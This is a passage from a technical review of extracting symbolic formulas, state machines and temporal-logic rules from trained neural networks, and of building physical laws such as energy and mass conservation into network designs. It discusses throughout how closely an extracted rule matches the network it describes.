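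Recovery of the formula depended on the version in much the same way. Over eight combinations of force and dimension, PySR recovered the force law from all eight bottleneck networks, six L1 networks, four KL networks and no standard ones. Both L1 failures involved charges. From an L1 network trained on springs in two dimensions, Eureqa returned

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

which is very nearly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), the pull of a spring whose natural length is 1. The result can depend on the search as well as the network. For springs in three dimensions with KL training, the paper gives 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz as an example of a failed reconstruction, but its table of PySR runs counts the same case as a success.

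The bottleneck version was best at recovering force laws, but it requires the investigator to know the dimension of the force in advance. Tan and colleagues later replaced it with a method that prunes message components during training, and report that it recovered all four force laws they tried without that knowledge. Another option is to have the network sum energies instead of forces. A version of Cranmer and colleagues' network that does this yielded 0.0019q₁q₂/r for charges q₁ and q₂, which is the correct form, plus terms that don't affect the motion.

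### When the formula beats the network

In these experiments the search fits the network's own messages, so the errors on the front measure fidelity to the network. Cranmer and colleagues then replace the components with the formulas and refit the constants to the original data, because errors accumulate when a formula approximates a network that itself approximates the data.

Refitting the formula to the data makes sense for a physicist, but the formula then describes the data instead of the network. Suppose a pendulum network follows the recurrence from earlier with a coefficient of 1.70, where the correct value is 1.732. Extraction would give 1.70, the coefficient the network uses. Refitting would give 1.732, and the formula would no longer show the network's error.

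The paper's best-known result raises the same problem. Cranmer and colleagues trained an L1 network on a simulation of the universe to predict how much extra matter surrounds a clump of dark matter, called a halo, based on nearby halos. This task is static and involves no forecasting. Only one of the network's 100 message components carried information. The search turned the network into a new formula with an average error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula scientists had designed by hand.

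They then repeated the procedure without the densest 20% of halos and tested on those.

| | Error on training halos | Error on held-out dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it, constants refitted | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula generalises much better than the network it came from, which is good evidence that it captures something about dark matter. Their predictions must therefore differ. By the triangle inequality, the average absolute gap between them is at least 0.142 − 0.0892, or about 0.053, on the dense halos and at least 0.018 on the training halos. In Zhou's terms, this is rule extraction "using" a network. The network made the search feasible, and the preference for short formulas then removed some of what the network had learned, including whatever made it fail on dense halos.

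### How much Newton the solar-system network already had

Lemos and colleagues applied the method to real orbits. They took NASA's positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at 30-minute intervals, trained a graph network on 30 years of data and kept three more years for validation. They then ran PySR on the edge model's output at 500 points. Out of more than 100 million candidate formulas, the one with the highest score was Newton's law of gravitation:

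F = −G·M₁·M₂·**r**/r³

Here **r** is the displacement between the two bodies, r is its length, and G and the masses M₁ and M₂ are values learned from the data.

Much of Newtonian mechanics was built into the network before training. The edge model received only the displacement between two bodies and their masses, so its output couldn't depend on where in space they were. It computed one interaction for each pair and applied the negative of it to the second body, as Newton's third law requires. The network added up the interactions on each body and divided by a trainable number, as in the second law, so that number can be read as a mass. Lemos and colleagues also rotated the whole system randomly during training so that the network would learn to treat all directions alike.

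These choices even determine the direction of the force. Rotating space around the line between two bodies leaves their displacement unchanged. A force that rotates with the system must therefore stay unchanged too, so it must point along that line. The network had only to learn how the strength of the force depends on the distance and the two masses. This is the distinctive part of Newton's law of gravitation, but far less than all of his mechanics. The search was also easier because it received the distance as a ready-made variable and could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Lemos and colleagues say that the rediscovery was possible only because of such assumptions.

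They describe the formula as equivalent to the force law that the network implicitly learned, which is too strong. Orbits computed from the network drift away from the real ones after several months, while orbits computed from the formula with the same learned masses stay closer. Newton's law is the best short description of the edge model at the sampled points, but the edge model differs from it enough to affect a long forecast.

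In the last step, Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge model with the formula and estimated the masses of the solar system's bodies again, which cut the average error from 9.1% to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any others. Mercury and Venus, for instance, have no moons, so their masses could vary widely without changing the orbits much.

### Why several formulas can fit

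Data can leave a law's form undetermined, as well as its constants. A harmonic oscillator with ω = 1 and amplitude 1 has constant energy, so x² + v² = 1 at every moment. The equations x″ = −x and x″ = −x(x² + v²) therefore agree throughout this motion, and even perfect measurements of it could not distinguish them. But for a weight released from rest at x = 2, the first equation gives an acceleration of −2 and the second gives −8.

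Symbolic regression would choose the shorter equation, which is right in this case, but a preference for short formulas can also produce the wrong answer. Suppose a network has learned the true pendulum law, θ″ = −sin θ, with a typical error of 0.001, and that sine adds three units of complexity, as it does by default in Tan and colleagues' software. On swings below 0.2 radians, −θ and −sin θ both differ from the network's outputs by about 0.001. Sine adds almost no accuracy, so its score is close to zero and the search returns the linear rule, θ″ = −θ. If the samples from the same network extend to 2 radians, the linear rule's average error rises to about 0.29, sine scores 1.9, and the search returns the true law.

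Noise can also change which formula the search returns. In *Data-driven formulation of natural laws by recursive-LASSO-based symbolic regression*, Iwasaki and Ishida (2021) simulated 1,000 collisions between two balls, one of which first rolls down a hill, and searched for a formula for the hill's height. Without noise, they recovered the law of conservation of energy, with coefficients of 0.051 that match the correct value of 1/(2g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With heavy noise in the heights, the search returned a different formula, containing products of three velocities that do not appear in the law. Its accuracy was still comparable to a neural network's, so checking accuracy alone would not have exposed the error.

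A search for an equation can fit a network's own errors as if they were real structure, even though the network's outputs contain no measurement noise. Tan and colleagues had a small language model add pairs of three-digit numbers and fitted a formula to its answers. The correct formula, x₀ + x₁, was on the Pareto front, but a longer one containing terms such as 1/(x₀ − 70.16) scored better. Tan and colleagues interpreted the extra terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. Testing the longer formula on new sums would show whether it predicts the model's mistakes or only fits a few odd answers.

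*Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* (Morina, Scholl and Holler, 2026) proves that a search of this general kind must find the true law under certain conditions. The result covers partial differential equations (PDEs), which govern quantities that vary in both space and time, such as the temperature along a rod. The theorem assumes that the chosen family of formulas can express the true law, and that the measurements approach completeness while the noise approaches zero. Under these and some technical conditions, the method recovers a law that fits the data and, among such laws, favours those with the smallest complexity penalty. Guaranteeing that it recovers the true law also requires identifiability, which means that no two different candidate laws agree on the observed solution.

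Their counterexample is u = e^(x−t), where x is position and t is time. Its rate of change in time, uₜ, equals −u, and its slope in space, uₓ, equals u, so the equation uₜ = a₁u + a₂uₓ holds for every pair of coefficients that add up to −1. If uₜ = −u, the quantity decays in place. If uₜ = −uₓ, a fixed shape moves to the right. These are different physical processes, but even complete, noise-free data on this solution fit both. The method returned −0.982u − 0.016uₓ, which is close to pure decay, though nothing in the data favours that answer. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values doesn't favour it either, because −0.5u − 0.5uₓ has the same sum as −u.

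For u = (x + 2t)eᵗ, by contrast, u and uₓ are not proportional, and the only linear law that fits is uₜ = u + 2uₓ. The method returned 1.006u + 2.116uₓ with two spurious terms, −0.005uₓ² and −0.535. Results on harder problems varied. Among seven standard systems of ordinary differential equations, the recovered equations for competing species were close to the true ones. For another of the seven, a model of bacterial respiration, the best of 15 runs gave a long ratio of polynomials for one of the two equations, with errors of up to 1.95.

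Fitting an equation to a network instead of to data removes one obstacle, because the investigator can give the network inputs that the process never produces. If a network takes u and uₓ as separate inputs, setting u = 1 and uₓ = 3 shows how much it relies on each. But the result would describe only the network, because training on u = e^(x−t), where u and uₓ are always equal, would not have constrained the network's output at that point.

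### Putting the formula back into the network

Recent tools differ in whether they test a formula against the network or against the truth. In *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, Morales and Sheppard (2025) distil a trained model into formulas meant to explain the function it computes. A transformer proposes a formula for each variable's effect, leaving the constants blank, and an evolutionary search later tunes the constants of the combined formula. The authors report prediction errors inside and outside the training range, and how often the method recovers known physics equations. A high recovery rate supports the process claim, but it would support the behaviour claim only if the trained model had learned the equation closely.

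Tan and colleagues' SymTorch package allows a more direct test. It records the inputs and outputs of any component of a network, runs PySR on them and can replace the component with the resulting formula. If the formula describes what the component does, the altered network should make nearly the same predictions as the original, including its mistakes.

Tan and colleagues tried this on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions. They converted one simulated trajectory into high-dimensional data, trained a network to predict its rate of change, and replaced the network's central component with formulas. The original network was the most accurate on the training trajectory, but the version with formulas had a much lower average error on 200 new trajectories. They suggest that the original component had overfitted and learned piecewise shortcuts that didn't generalize. If so,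 the formulas describe the Lorenz system better than they describe the component. They also trained the rest of the network further with the formulas in place, which reduces the errors that the swap introduces. This produces a new model, so a test of fidelity to the original network has to come before this step.

SymTorch's SLIME method fits a formula to a model's outputs in a small region around one input. Tan and colleagues scored these formulas against the model's own predictions on held-out points from the same region. Across eight tabular datasets, with five regions in each, the formulas matched the model better than those from LIME, a common method that fits a linear formula. This test measures fidelity properly, but it supports claims about the model's behaviour only in the region tested.

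Replacement tests also need controls. Tan and colleagues replaced parts of a language model's layers with formulas, after compressing each part's inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to 8. Replacing one layer raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 0.444. When they applied the same compression to the original layer without a formula, perplexity rose by nearly the same amount at most settings, so most of the damage came from the compression. Skipping the layers altogether did more harm than replacing them with formulas. Without that comparison, a small rise in perplexity might only have meant that the layer contributed little.

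## Extracting logical rules and state machines from sequence models

A formula suits a model whose output varies smoothly with a few measured quantities. But many sequence models make discrete decisions, such as whether a heartbeat is healthy or whether an exchange rate will rise tomorrow. A state machine can describe such a model using a small memory that changes with each new symbol. A temporal-logic rule can describe it using a condition on the series, such as "the voltage stays above 0.5 for the next ten readings".

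### Boxes in the hidden state

A state machine needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", to check whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. It starts in "even", a 1 switches it to the other state, and a 0 changes nothing. It accepts the string if it is in "even" after the last symbol. Computer scientists call a set of strings a language, and a language is regular if some machine with finitely many states accepts exactly the strings in it.

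A recurrent network also processes a string one symbol at a time, updating a list of numbers called its hidden state after each symbol. These numbers vary continuously, so extracting a state machine requires deciding which hidden states to treat as the same.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, split the range of each hidden unit's value into q equal intervals, dividing the space of hidden states into boxes. Their algorithm starts at the network's initial state, feeds in each possible symbol, records which box the network moves to, and repeats this from every new box until no more appear. Each visited box becomes a state of the extracted machine. If several hidden states land in the same box, the first to arrive determines where that box leads. A standard procedure then merges states that can be combined without changing the machine's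 output.

Different values of q can give different machines, several of which may classify every training string correctly. Omlin and Giles recommend choosing the smallest of these. They trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state machine, then tested the networks and the extracted machines on random strings of 1,000 symbols. On average, the networks misclassified 4.59% of the test strings, compared with 0.02% for the smallest machines and 4.41% for the other machines that fitted the training strings.

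This is an excellent result for a claim about the underlying process, since the extracted machine matched the original language far better than the network did. But the machine is an imperfect explanation of the network. The machine is wrong on 0.02% of strings and the network on 4.59%, so they must disagree on at least 4.57%. Omlin and Giles scored their machines against the original language, which they wanted to recover, and not against the networks.

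A made-up network with a single hidden number h shows how the gap can arise. Let h start at 0.1. A 0 moves h a tenth of the way towards 0.5, and a 1 does the same and then reflects h across 0.5. The network outputs "odd" if h is above 0.51. Using two boxes that meet at 0.5, the algorithm follows h from 0.1 to 0.14 on a 0 and to 0.86 on a 1, then from 0.86 to 0.824 or 0.176. It returns the correct two-state machine. But h moves closer to 0.5 with every symbol and can no longer exceed 0.51 after 36 symbols, so the network outputs "even" for every string at least that long. A machine that matched the network exactly would need 71 states, because it would also have to count symbols. Omlin and Giles likewise attribute their networks' errors on long strings to an internal representation that grows less stable with length.

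### Learning a machine from queries

The L* algorithm, which Angluin published in 1987, builds its machine without using hidden states. It rests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) summarises. Two strings are equivalent if, whatever symbols are added to the end of both, the resulting strings are either both in the language or both outside it. A language is regular exactly when strings fall into finitely many such classes, and the classes are the states of the smallest machine that accepts it. In the language of strings with an even number of 1s, 0 is equivalent to 11 but not to 1.

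L* needs answers to membership queries ("is this string in the language?") and equivalence queries ("is this machine right, and if not, which string does it get wrong?"). *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a trained network to answer both. The run is short for a network that has learned the even-1s language. We write ε for the empty string.

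1. L* queries ε, 0 and 1. The network accepts ε and 0 and rejects 1.
2. The string 1 gets a different verdict from ε, so it must lead to a new state. The string 0 gets the same verdict, so L* provisionally returns it to the starting state.
3. L* queries 10 and 11 to see where the new state leads. The network rejects 10 and accepts 11, so a 0 stays in the new state and a 1 returns to the start.
4. Both states now have a transition for each symbol. L* proposes the two-state machine, and the equivalence query finds no counterexample.

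Suppose instead that training covered only strings with at most two 1s, and that the network accepts every string with three or more. The five membership queries have the same answers as before, so L* proposes the same machine. This time the equivalence query can return 111, which the machine rejects and the network accepts. L* has been treating ε and 11 as the same state, but appending a 1 to each gives 1, which the network rejects, and 111, which it accepts. L* therefore adds "append a 1" as a test for every state.

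| String so far | Network's verdict | Verdict after one more 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | reject | no 1s |
| 0 | accept | reject | no 1s |
| 1 | reject | accept | one 1 |
| 11 | accept | accept | two or more 1s |
| 111 | accept | accept | two or more 1s |

The new machine has three states and rejects only strings with exactly one 1, which matches the network's behavior but not the language.

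The equivalence query is the hard part, because nobody can compare a machine with a network on every string. Weiss and colleagues build a second machine from the network's hidden states, starting by grouping all of them in a single box, and compare it with the machine L* proposes as they explore both. When the two machines disagree on a string, the algorithm runs the network on it. If the result from L*'s machine differs from the network's, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise the boxes are too coarse, and the algorithm splits one. The search ends when the two machines agree or time runs out.

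Weiss and colleagues scored the extracted machines against the networks, so their figures measure fidelity. For networks with 100 hidden units per layer that had learned random ten-state machines, the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states and agreed with the networks on an average of at least 99.9% of random strings, even when the strings were 1,000 symbols long. They also applied Omlin and Giles's box method to their networks, dividing the range of each hidden number into only two intervals. The resulting machines often had over 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

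The search for counterexamples can also expose errors that ordinary testing misses. One network trained to recognise balanced parentheses classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. When L* used random strings for its equivalence queries, the resulting machine agreed with the network on 87.12% of the training strings and handled two levels of nesting. Searching through the hidden states instead produced a machine that agreed on 99.98% and handled eight levels. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Another network, which classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings correctly, accepted "25.net" as an email address.

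### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1994), in *Fool's Gold*, argued that clustering a network's hidden states can produce a state machine that the network doesn't implement. Two states are computationally equivalent only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and being close together doesn't guarantee this.

In one of Kolen's examples, a rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. An observer records A, B or C according to which third of the range the number is in. Both 0.1 and 0.2 are in A, but 0.1 moves to 0.2, still in A, while 0.2 moves to 0.4, in B. Someone who saw only the letters could mistake this deterministic rule for a random process. Using smaller regions only delays the problem, because the gap between two nearby numbers doubles at each step. Kolen found similar behaviour in a small recurrent network, where 1,000 starting points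 within 0.01 of a common centre had spread across the network's whole range of activity after 50 steps.

Clustering methods still produce such conflicts. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) keeps the most common transition for each cluster and symbol, and splits clusters to resolve conflicting transitions. This splitting would never end on the doubling rule.

In Kolen's other argument, an observer watches a white dot on a spinning wheel and records r or l at regular intervals, according to which side the dot is on. Twelve readings per turn give six r's followed by six l's. Across many wheels with different speeds, the runs can be of any length, but a run of r's and the following run of l's differ in length by at most one. To recognise these sequences, a machine must keep a count of r's that has no upper limit, which no finite-state machine can do. It needs a stack, a memory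 that grows as required. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the runs come in threes and one stack isn't enough. Because the wheels are the same in both cases, Kolen concluded that the researcher's bias determines which machine a physical system appears to be.

L* addresses much of this. It uses the same definition of a state as Kolen, in which two input sequences share a state if the outputs are identical for all continuations. Weiss and colleagues show that concrete inputs to the network justify every separate state in the final machine, so a badly drawn box can't add a spurious state. In the flawed network above, 11 has its own state because the network itself treats 1 and 111 differently.

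The method can still miss states, because the boxes guide the search for counterexamples. As Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, agreement between their two machines doesn't guarantee that either matches the network. In one experiment, the search accepted a two-state machine that matched its network poorly. The search could also miss the fault in the network with the fading hidden number, which only strings of 36 or more symbols reveal. Testing the final machine on long random strings would expose this fault.

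Other networks may not be reducible to a small machine. When L* ran out of time on the email network, its machine had 134 states and nearly random accuracy on the training strings. The diagram alone does not show this, so an extracted machine should be reported with its fidelity and whether the search finished.

The wheel example also still partly applies. The task fixes both the symbols and the accept-or-reject output for strings of parentheses, but somebody has to choose how to divide voltage or temperature readings into symbols, and a different choice may give a different machine. L* also builds its states from outputs alone, so it supports claims only about a network's behaviour. Two networks with identical outputs have the same smallest machine, even if their hidden states differ.

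### Do hidden states really merge?

Some networks have hidden states organised like a state machine. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* cites a 1996 proof by Casey that if a recurrent network robustly learns a regular language, its hidden states must be organised to match the language's state machine. "Robustly" means, roughly, that small disturbances to the hidden state don't spoil the result, so the proof doesn't cover the fading network. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that networks can become true finite-state machines after long enough training.

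Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, tracked this development on the even-1s problem. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on all strings of up to ten symbols and extracted a state machine after each pass through the data. They gave every string its own state and merged two states only when their hidden activations coincided. Identical activations produce identical outputs for any later input, so this method meets Kolen's definition without dividing the activation space into boxes.

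Early in training, the state machine had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a tree with a separate branch for each training string, in effect memorising them. When the training error reached zero, the states began to merge. Once the machine had become finite, the network generalised to far longer strings, which Van Rossem and Saxe tested up to length 10,000. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every possible future output. Some redundant states for short strings can survive, so the machine inside the network may have more states than the two-state machine while giving the same outputs.

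Their explanation is that the output varies continuously with the hidden state. If two strings require the same outputs and the network already handles one correctly, moving the other's hidden state closer to the first's reduces the error. Training can therefore bring the two hidden states together without explicitly rewarding a small state machine.

Transformers have no single hidden state that carries everything forward, so evidence from recurrent networks may not apply to them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a process that moves at random among four hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. It sorted the activations into four clusters, counted the transitions between clusters, and compared them with the true transition probabilities using KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.

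| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

In the easiest case, clustering the states of an untrained network also recovers much of the process, because random weights still pass on information about the input and the symbols reveal the state. The machine recovered from the trained network is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything. Training made a clear difference only in the moderate case.

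These scores compare the clusters with the process, so X tested the model itself by replacing activations with others from the same cluster or a different one. Replacements from a different cluster changed the output more, by 0.227 in the easiest case, 0.072 in the moderate case and only 0.002 in the hardest. The trained network's output therefore depends on the clusters when the symbols are informative, even where an untrained network yields nearly the same transitions.

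### Machines for exchange rates

These methods work on strings of symbols, so a continuous series must first be converted into one. In *Noisy Time Series Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks and Grammatical Inference*, Giles, Lawrence and Tsoi (2001) converted five daily exchange rate series with a self-organizing map, which groups similar inputs. They then trained recurrent networks on the symbols and extracted state machines from the networks. The system got the direction of the next day's change wrong 47.1% of the time, or about 40% when it skipped low-confidence cases. The machines contained familiar trading rules such as trend following (betting that a movement will continue) and mean reversion (betting that it will reverse).

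*Understanding Time-Series Networks* used the tree-building method TREPAN to extract a tree from a network that forecasts the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree's predictions were as accurate as the network's.

When forecasts are this uncertain, equal accuracy is very weak evidence of fidelity. If a rule and a network are each right on 52.9% of days, they could agree on as few as 5.8% of days. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about half. So 95% agreement with an exchange-rate network would be much stronger evidence that a rule describes the network than 95% agreement with an accurate pendulum model would be for that model.

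Converting readings to symbols also loses information. L* tries every symbol from every state, which is impossible when the inputs can be any real number. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) instead uses recorded runs of the network to build machines that handle an infinite range of inputs.

### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) formulas apply directly to numerical readings, without first converting them to symbols. The basic statements are thresholds such as x > 0.5. Logical operators combine these statements, and the temporal operators "always" and "eventually" apply them to a stretch of time. Full STL also has "until", which requires one condition to hold until another does. Each formula is true or false for a given series, and it also has a robustness score, which is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails.

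| Formula | Robustness score at time t |
|---|---|
| x > c | x(t) − c |
| not A | minus the score of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A, from a to b steps ahead | the lowest score of A from t + a to t + b |
| eventually A, from a to b steps ahead | the highest score of A from t + a to t + b |

For the readings 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 and the formula "x stays above 0.5", the margins over the threshold are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The robustness score is the smallest margin, 0.1, so the formula stays true if every reading changes by less than 0.1.

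Operators can be nested. In "At some point x exceeds 0.65 for two readings in a row", the first pair of readings scores 0.05 and the other two pairs each score −0.05. One successful pair is enough to satisfy the formula, so its score is the highest of the three, 0.05.

A robustness score measures the distance between a series and the rule's own boundary. It is calculated without the classifier, so it doesn't measure how well the rule explains the classifier. For example, a classifier might accept any series whose average exceeds 0.7. The readings above have an average of 0.75, so the classifier accepts them, as does the rule "x stays above 0.5". If the third reading drops from 0.6 to 0.45, the rule's score falls to −0.05 and the rule rejects the series, but the classifier still accepts it because the average is 0.7125. Robustness is still useful for designing tests, because if the rule describes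 the classifier, a small change to a series with a score near zero should flip the classifier's output.

### Learning from labels or from outputs

A program can learn an STL formula by starting from a template, such as "x stays above c from step a to step b", and searching for the values of a, b and c that best separate two classes. More elaborate methods also search over templates, much as symbolic regression searches over formulas, or arrange several conditions in a decision tree. The robustness score helps guide the search because it measures how close a formula is to classifying a series correctly, which a true-or-false result doesn't show.

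The classes may come from the data's labels or from a classifier's outputs. In this invented example, a process is stable if all its readings stay above 0.5, and the classifier misclassifies one series.

| Lowest reading | Label | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | stable | stable |
| 0.55 | stable | stable |
| 0.52 | stable | stable |
| 0.47 | unstable | stable |
| 0.41 | unstable | unstable |
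| 0.30 | unstable | unstable |

A learner that places the threshold midway between the classes will produce the rule "x stays above 0.495" when fitted to the labels. This rule matches all six labels and five of the classifier's six outputs. When fitted to the outputs, the learner will produce "x stays above 0.44", which matches all six outputs and five of the six labels.

Only the formula learned from the classifier's outputs could explain the classifier, because the formula learned from the labels would be the same for any classifier.

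A rule learned from a model's outputs can fit the six series above and fail on a seventh, so its fidelity has to be measured on series that the learner hasn't seen. Stan and colleagues found that evaluation practices vary widely across research on symbolic explanations, and they recommend reporting faithfulness to the model alongside accuracy.

### Local rules for one classification

A complicated classifier may follow no short rule overall but still behave simply around one series. LASTS, which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for a rule that describes this local behavior. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a series into a few numbers and reconstructs it. LASTS varies these numbers to create similar artificial series, runs the classifier on each, and trains a decision tree on the outputs. The tree splits on whether a series contains particular short shapes.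 The original series' path through the tree gives its rule, and a nearby path to a different class shows what would have to change for the series to be classified differently.

As with SLIME's local formulas, the tree's score on fresh artificial series from the same neighbourhood measures local fidelity. A high score can be misleading. If the classifier puts 90% of the neighbours in one class, a rule that always predicts that class has 90% fidelity, so a tree with 96% fidelity improves on that rule by only six of a possible ten percentage points. The score also depends on the autoencoder, which determines what counts as a similar series, just as saliency maps depend on the choice of filler.

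### Trees that reason about intervals

An ordinary decision tree does not represent time, so people usually give it summary features such as each variable's maximum. This loses the order of events. For example, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 have the same maximum, but only the first rises before it falls. Temporal decision trees keep the whole series. Each split tests whether some interval meets a condition and how it relates in time to another interval.

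*Neural-symbolic temporal decision trees for multivariate time series classification* (Pagliarini, Scaboro and colleagues, 2024) bases these splits on Halpern and Shoham's interval temporal logic, which has twelve relations between two different intervals, such as one overlapping the other. The paper applies the trees to recordings of coughs and breaths, where a rule might link a repeated breathing sound that overlaps with rhonchi, a low noise like snoring, to a particular infection.

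These trees learn from diagnostic labels rather than from a neural network. Each tree is itself the classifier, so its rules describe it perfectly, and accuracy is the main thing left to test. The same holds for MAGNETS, a network designed to be readable and presented in *When, How Long and How Much?* (Forest, Wei and Fink, 2025). It summarises selected stretches of the input as a small set of concepts and combines them additively to predict a number. Neither approach can explain an already trained network unless that network's outputs replace the labels as the training target.

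Pagliarini and colleagues also combine temporal trees with neural networks. A network can make the final classification at a leaf, supply the features for the splits, or replace the root and weigh the decisions of several subtrees. With a network at the leaf, two recordings can follow the same readable path and still receive different diagnoses. The path then explains how the classifier grouped the recordings, but explaining the network's final decision requires a separate rule.

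## Building a known law into the network

A rule extracted after training may not match how the network makes its predictions. Designers can try to avoid this problem by imposing a known law from the start. They can penalize violations of the law during training, use an architecture that cannot break it, or have the network compute its forecasts from a few named quantities.

### Penalties for breaking the law

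Physics-informed training adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = mean of (f − y)² + λ × mean of r²

Here f is the forecast, y is the reading, and r is the residual, the amount by which the network's output violates the law. The weight λ sets how much violations count. For a network that outputs a pendulum's angle θ at any given time, the residual is θ″ + ω² sin θ, which is zero wherever the law holds. The residual doesn't contain a reading, so the designer can penalise violations at times when nobody measured the pendulum, which helps when data are scarce.

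A penalty for violating the law gives only approximate compliance. Suppose a forecaster uses the recurrence x(n+1) = a·x(n) − x(n−1), with one adjustable coefficient a. The best fit to noisy readings is a = 1.70, but the law requires 1.732. If the loss is (a − 1.70)² + λ(a − 1.732)², training gives a = 1.716 when λ = 1 and 1.729 when λ = 9. The penalty also applies only at the points where the designer computes it, so a network penalised only on swings below 0.2 radians may violate the law at 2 radians. Even a forecast with a small residual can be wrong. A motionless pendulum obeys the law, so a network that predicts no motion for a swinging pendulum incurs no penalty.

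Penalties remain popular because they can be used when nobody has a suitable architecture that enforces the law exactly. *Physics-Informed CNN-LSTM for Street-Scale Urban Flood Prediction* (2026) uses them to encode gravity, mass conservation and consistency with the terrain in a network that predicts water depth on a 128 × 128 grid.

### Energy that stays constant by design

For an oscillator of unit mass with position q and momentum p, the energy is H = ½p² + ½ω²q². Hamilton's equations derive the motion from this function:

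dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Here they give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −ω²q, which is the law of the harmonic oscillator again. A Hamiltonian neural network (HNN), a design that Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns an energy function Ĥ from data and computes the motion from its slopes. Along any forecast, Ĥ changes at the rate

(∂Ĥ/∂q)(∂Ĥ/∂p) − (∂Ĥ/∂p)(∂Ĥ/∂q) = 0

so it stays constant for every input, however unlike the training data, apart from small numerical errors.

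Nothing ensures that Ĥ is the true energy, though. Take ω = 1 and suppose the network has learned the linear pendulum rule, so that Ĥ = ½p² + ½θ². If the pendulum starts at rest at 2 radians, Ĥ equals 2 throughout the forecast. The true energy, ½p² + 1 − cos θ, should also stay constant, but it rises 41%, from 1.42 at the start to 2 when the pendulum passes its lowest point.

*Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) investigated why HNNs forecast well by comparing them with neural ODEs, networks that output the state's rate of change directly and use a numerical solver to compute later states. The tests mainly used simulated chains of pendulums and pendulums on springs, and the forecasts were 20 times as long as the training sequences.

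Energy conservation did not explain the HNNs' advantage. HNNs and neural ODEs with the same forecast error violated conservation of the true energy by about the same amount, and the violation grew steadily with time in both. Training on motion constrains only the slopes of Ĥ, and small errors in slope can add up to a large error in energy.

Hamiltonian motion also has a property called symplectic structure. In a system with one position and one momentum, this means that a patch of starting states keeps its area as the states evolve. Gruver and colleagues trained neural ODEs with a penalty for violating this property. The networks learned to preserve it, but their long forecasts did not consistently improve.

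Most of the gain came from a much simpler assumption, that position changes at a rate equal to velocity, which leaves the network only the acceleration to learn. Neural ODEs with this assumption came close to HNNs, and matched them on many systems. HNNs kept an advantage on systems described by joint angles, where the energy is a simpler function than the accelerations derived from it. The advantage disappeared on spring pendulums in ordinary coordinates.

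The assumption that helped is closer to a definition than a law. It holds with or without friction, so an HNN's accuracy is weak evidence that conserving energy helped. The extra constraint can also reduce accuracy. On simulated robots, which touch the ground and receive motor commands, HNNs did worse than plain neural ODEs on every system tested, and neural ODEs that learned only the acceleration did best. But plain neural ODEs beat both alternatives on a magnetic pendulum and a rotor.

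### Networks that cannot create water

An LSTM (long short-term memory) network is a recurrent network whose gates control what its memory cells take in, keep and release. In *MC-LSTM* (2021), Hoedt and colleagues changed it so that the cells hold amounts of a conserved substance. For a river basin, the substance is water and the input x is the day's rain. *Fast-Slow Streamflow Model Using Mass-Conserving LSTM* (2021) writes out the daily update:

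m = R·c(t−1) + i·x(t)

c(t) = (1 − o)·m

h(t) = o·m

The gate i divides the rain among the cells, and R moves stored water between them. Both use fractions that add up to 1, so they cannot create or destroy water. The output gate o then splits each cell's water m into a part h that leaves and a part c that stays.

Suppose two cells hold 30 and 10 mm of water and 10 mm of rain falls. If a fifth of the first cell's water moves to the second and the rain splits 7 to 3, the cells hold 31 and 19 mm. If the output gate then releases 10% of the first and 20% of the second, 6.9 mm leaves and 43.1 mm stays. These amounts must add up to 50 mm, the initial 40 mm plus the rain.

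Some rain never reaches the river because it evaporates or sinks deep underground. The network reserves some cells for these unobserved losses and leaves them out of the streamflow. If the second cell has this role, the river receives only 3.1 mm, but other gate values could send it almost any amount between 0 and 50 mm without breaking the law. For every input, the network is guaranteed not to predict a river that carries more water than the basin holds. It must still learn when and how fast the river rises, and its gates are as hard to read as those of an ordinary LSTM.

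Basins can also gain water that no rain gauge records, for instance from springs. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) describes a relaxed version that allows unobserved inputs. This is more realistic, but if unobserved inputs and losses were both unlimited, any predicted streamflow would satisfy the mass balance.

### Does conserving water improve forecasts?

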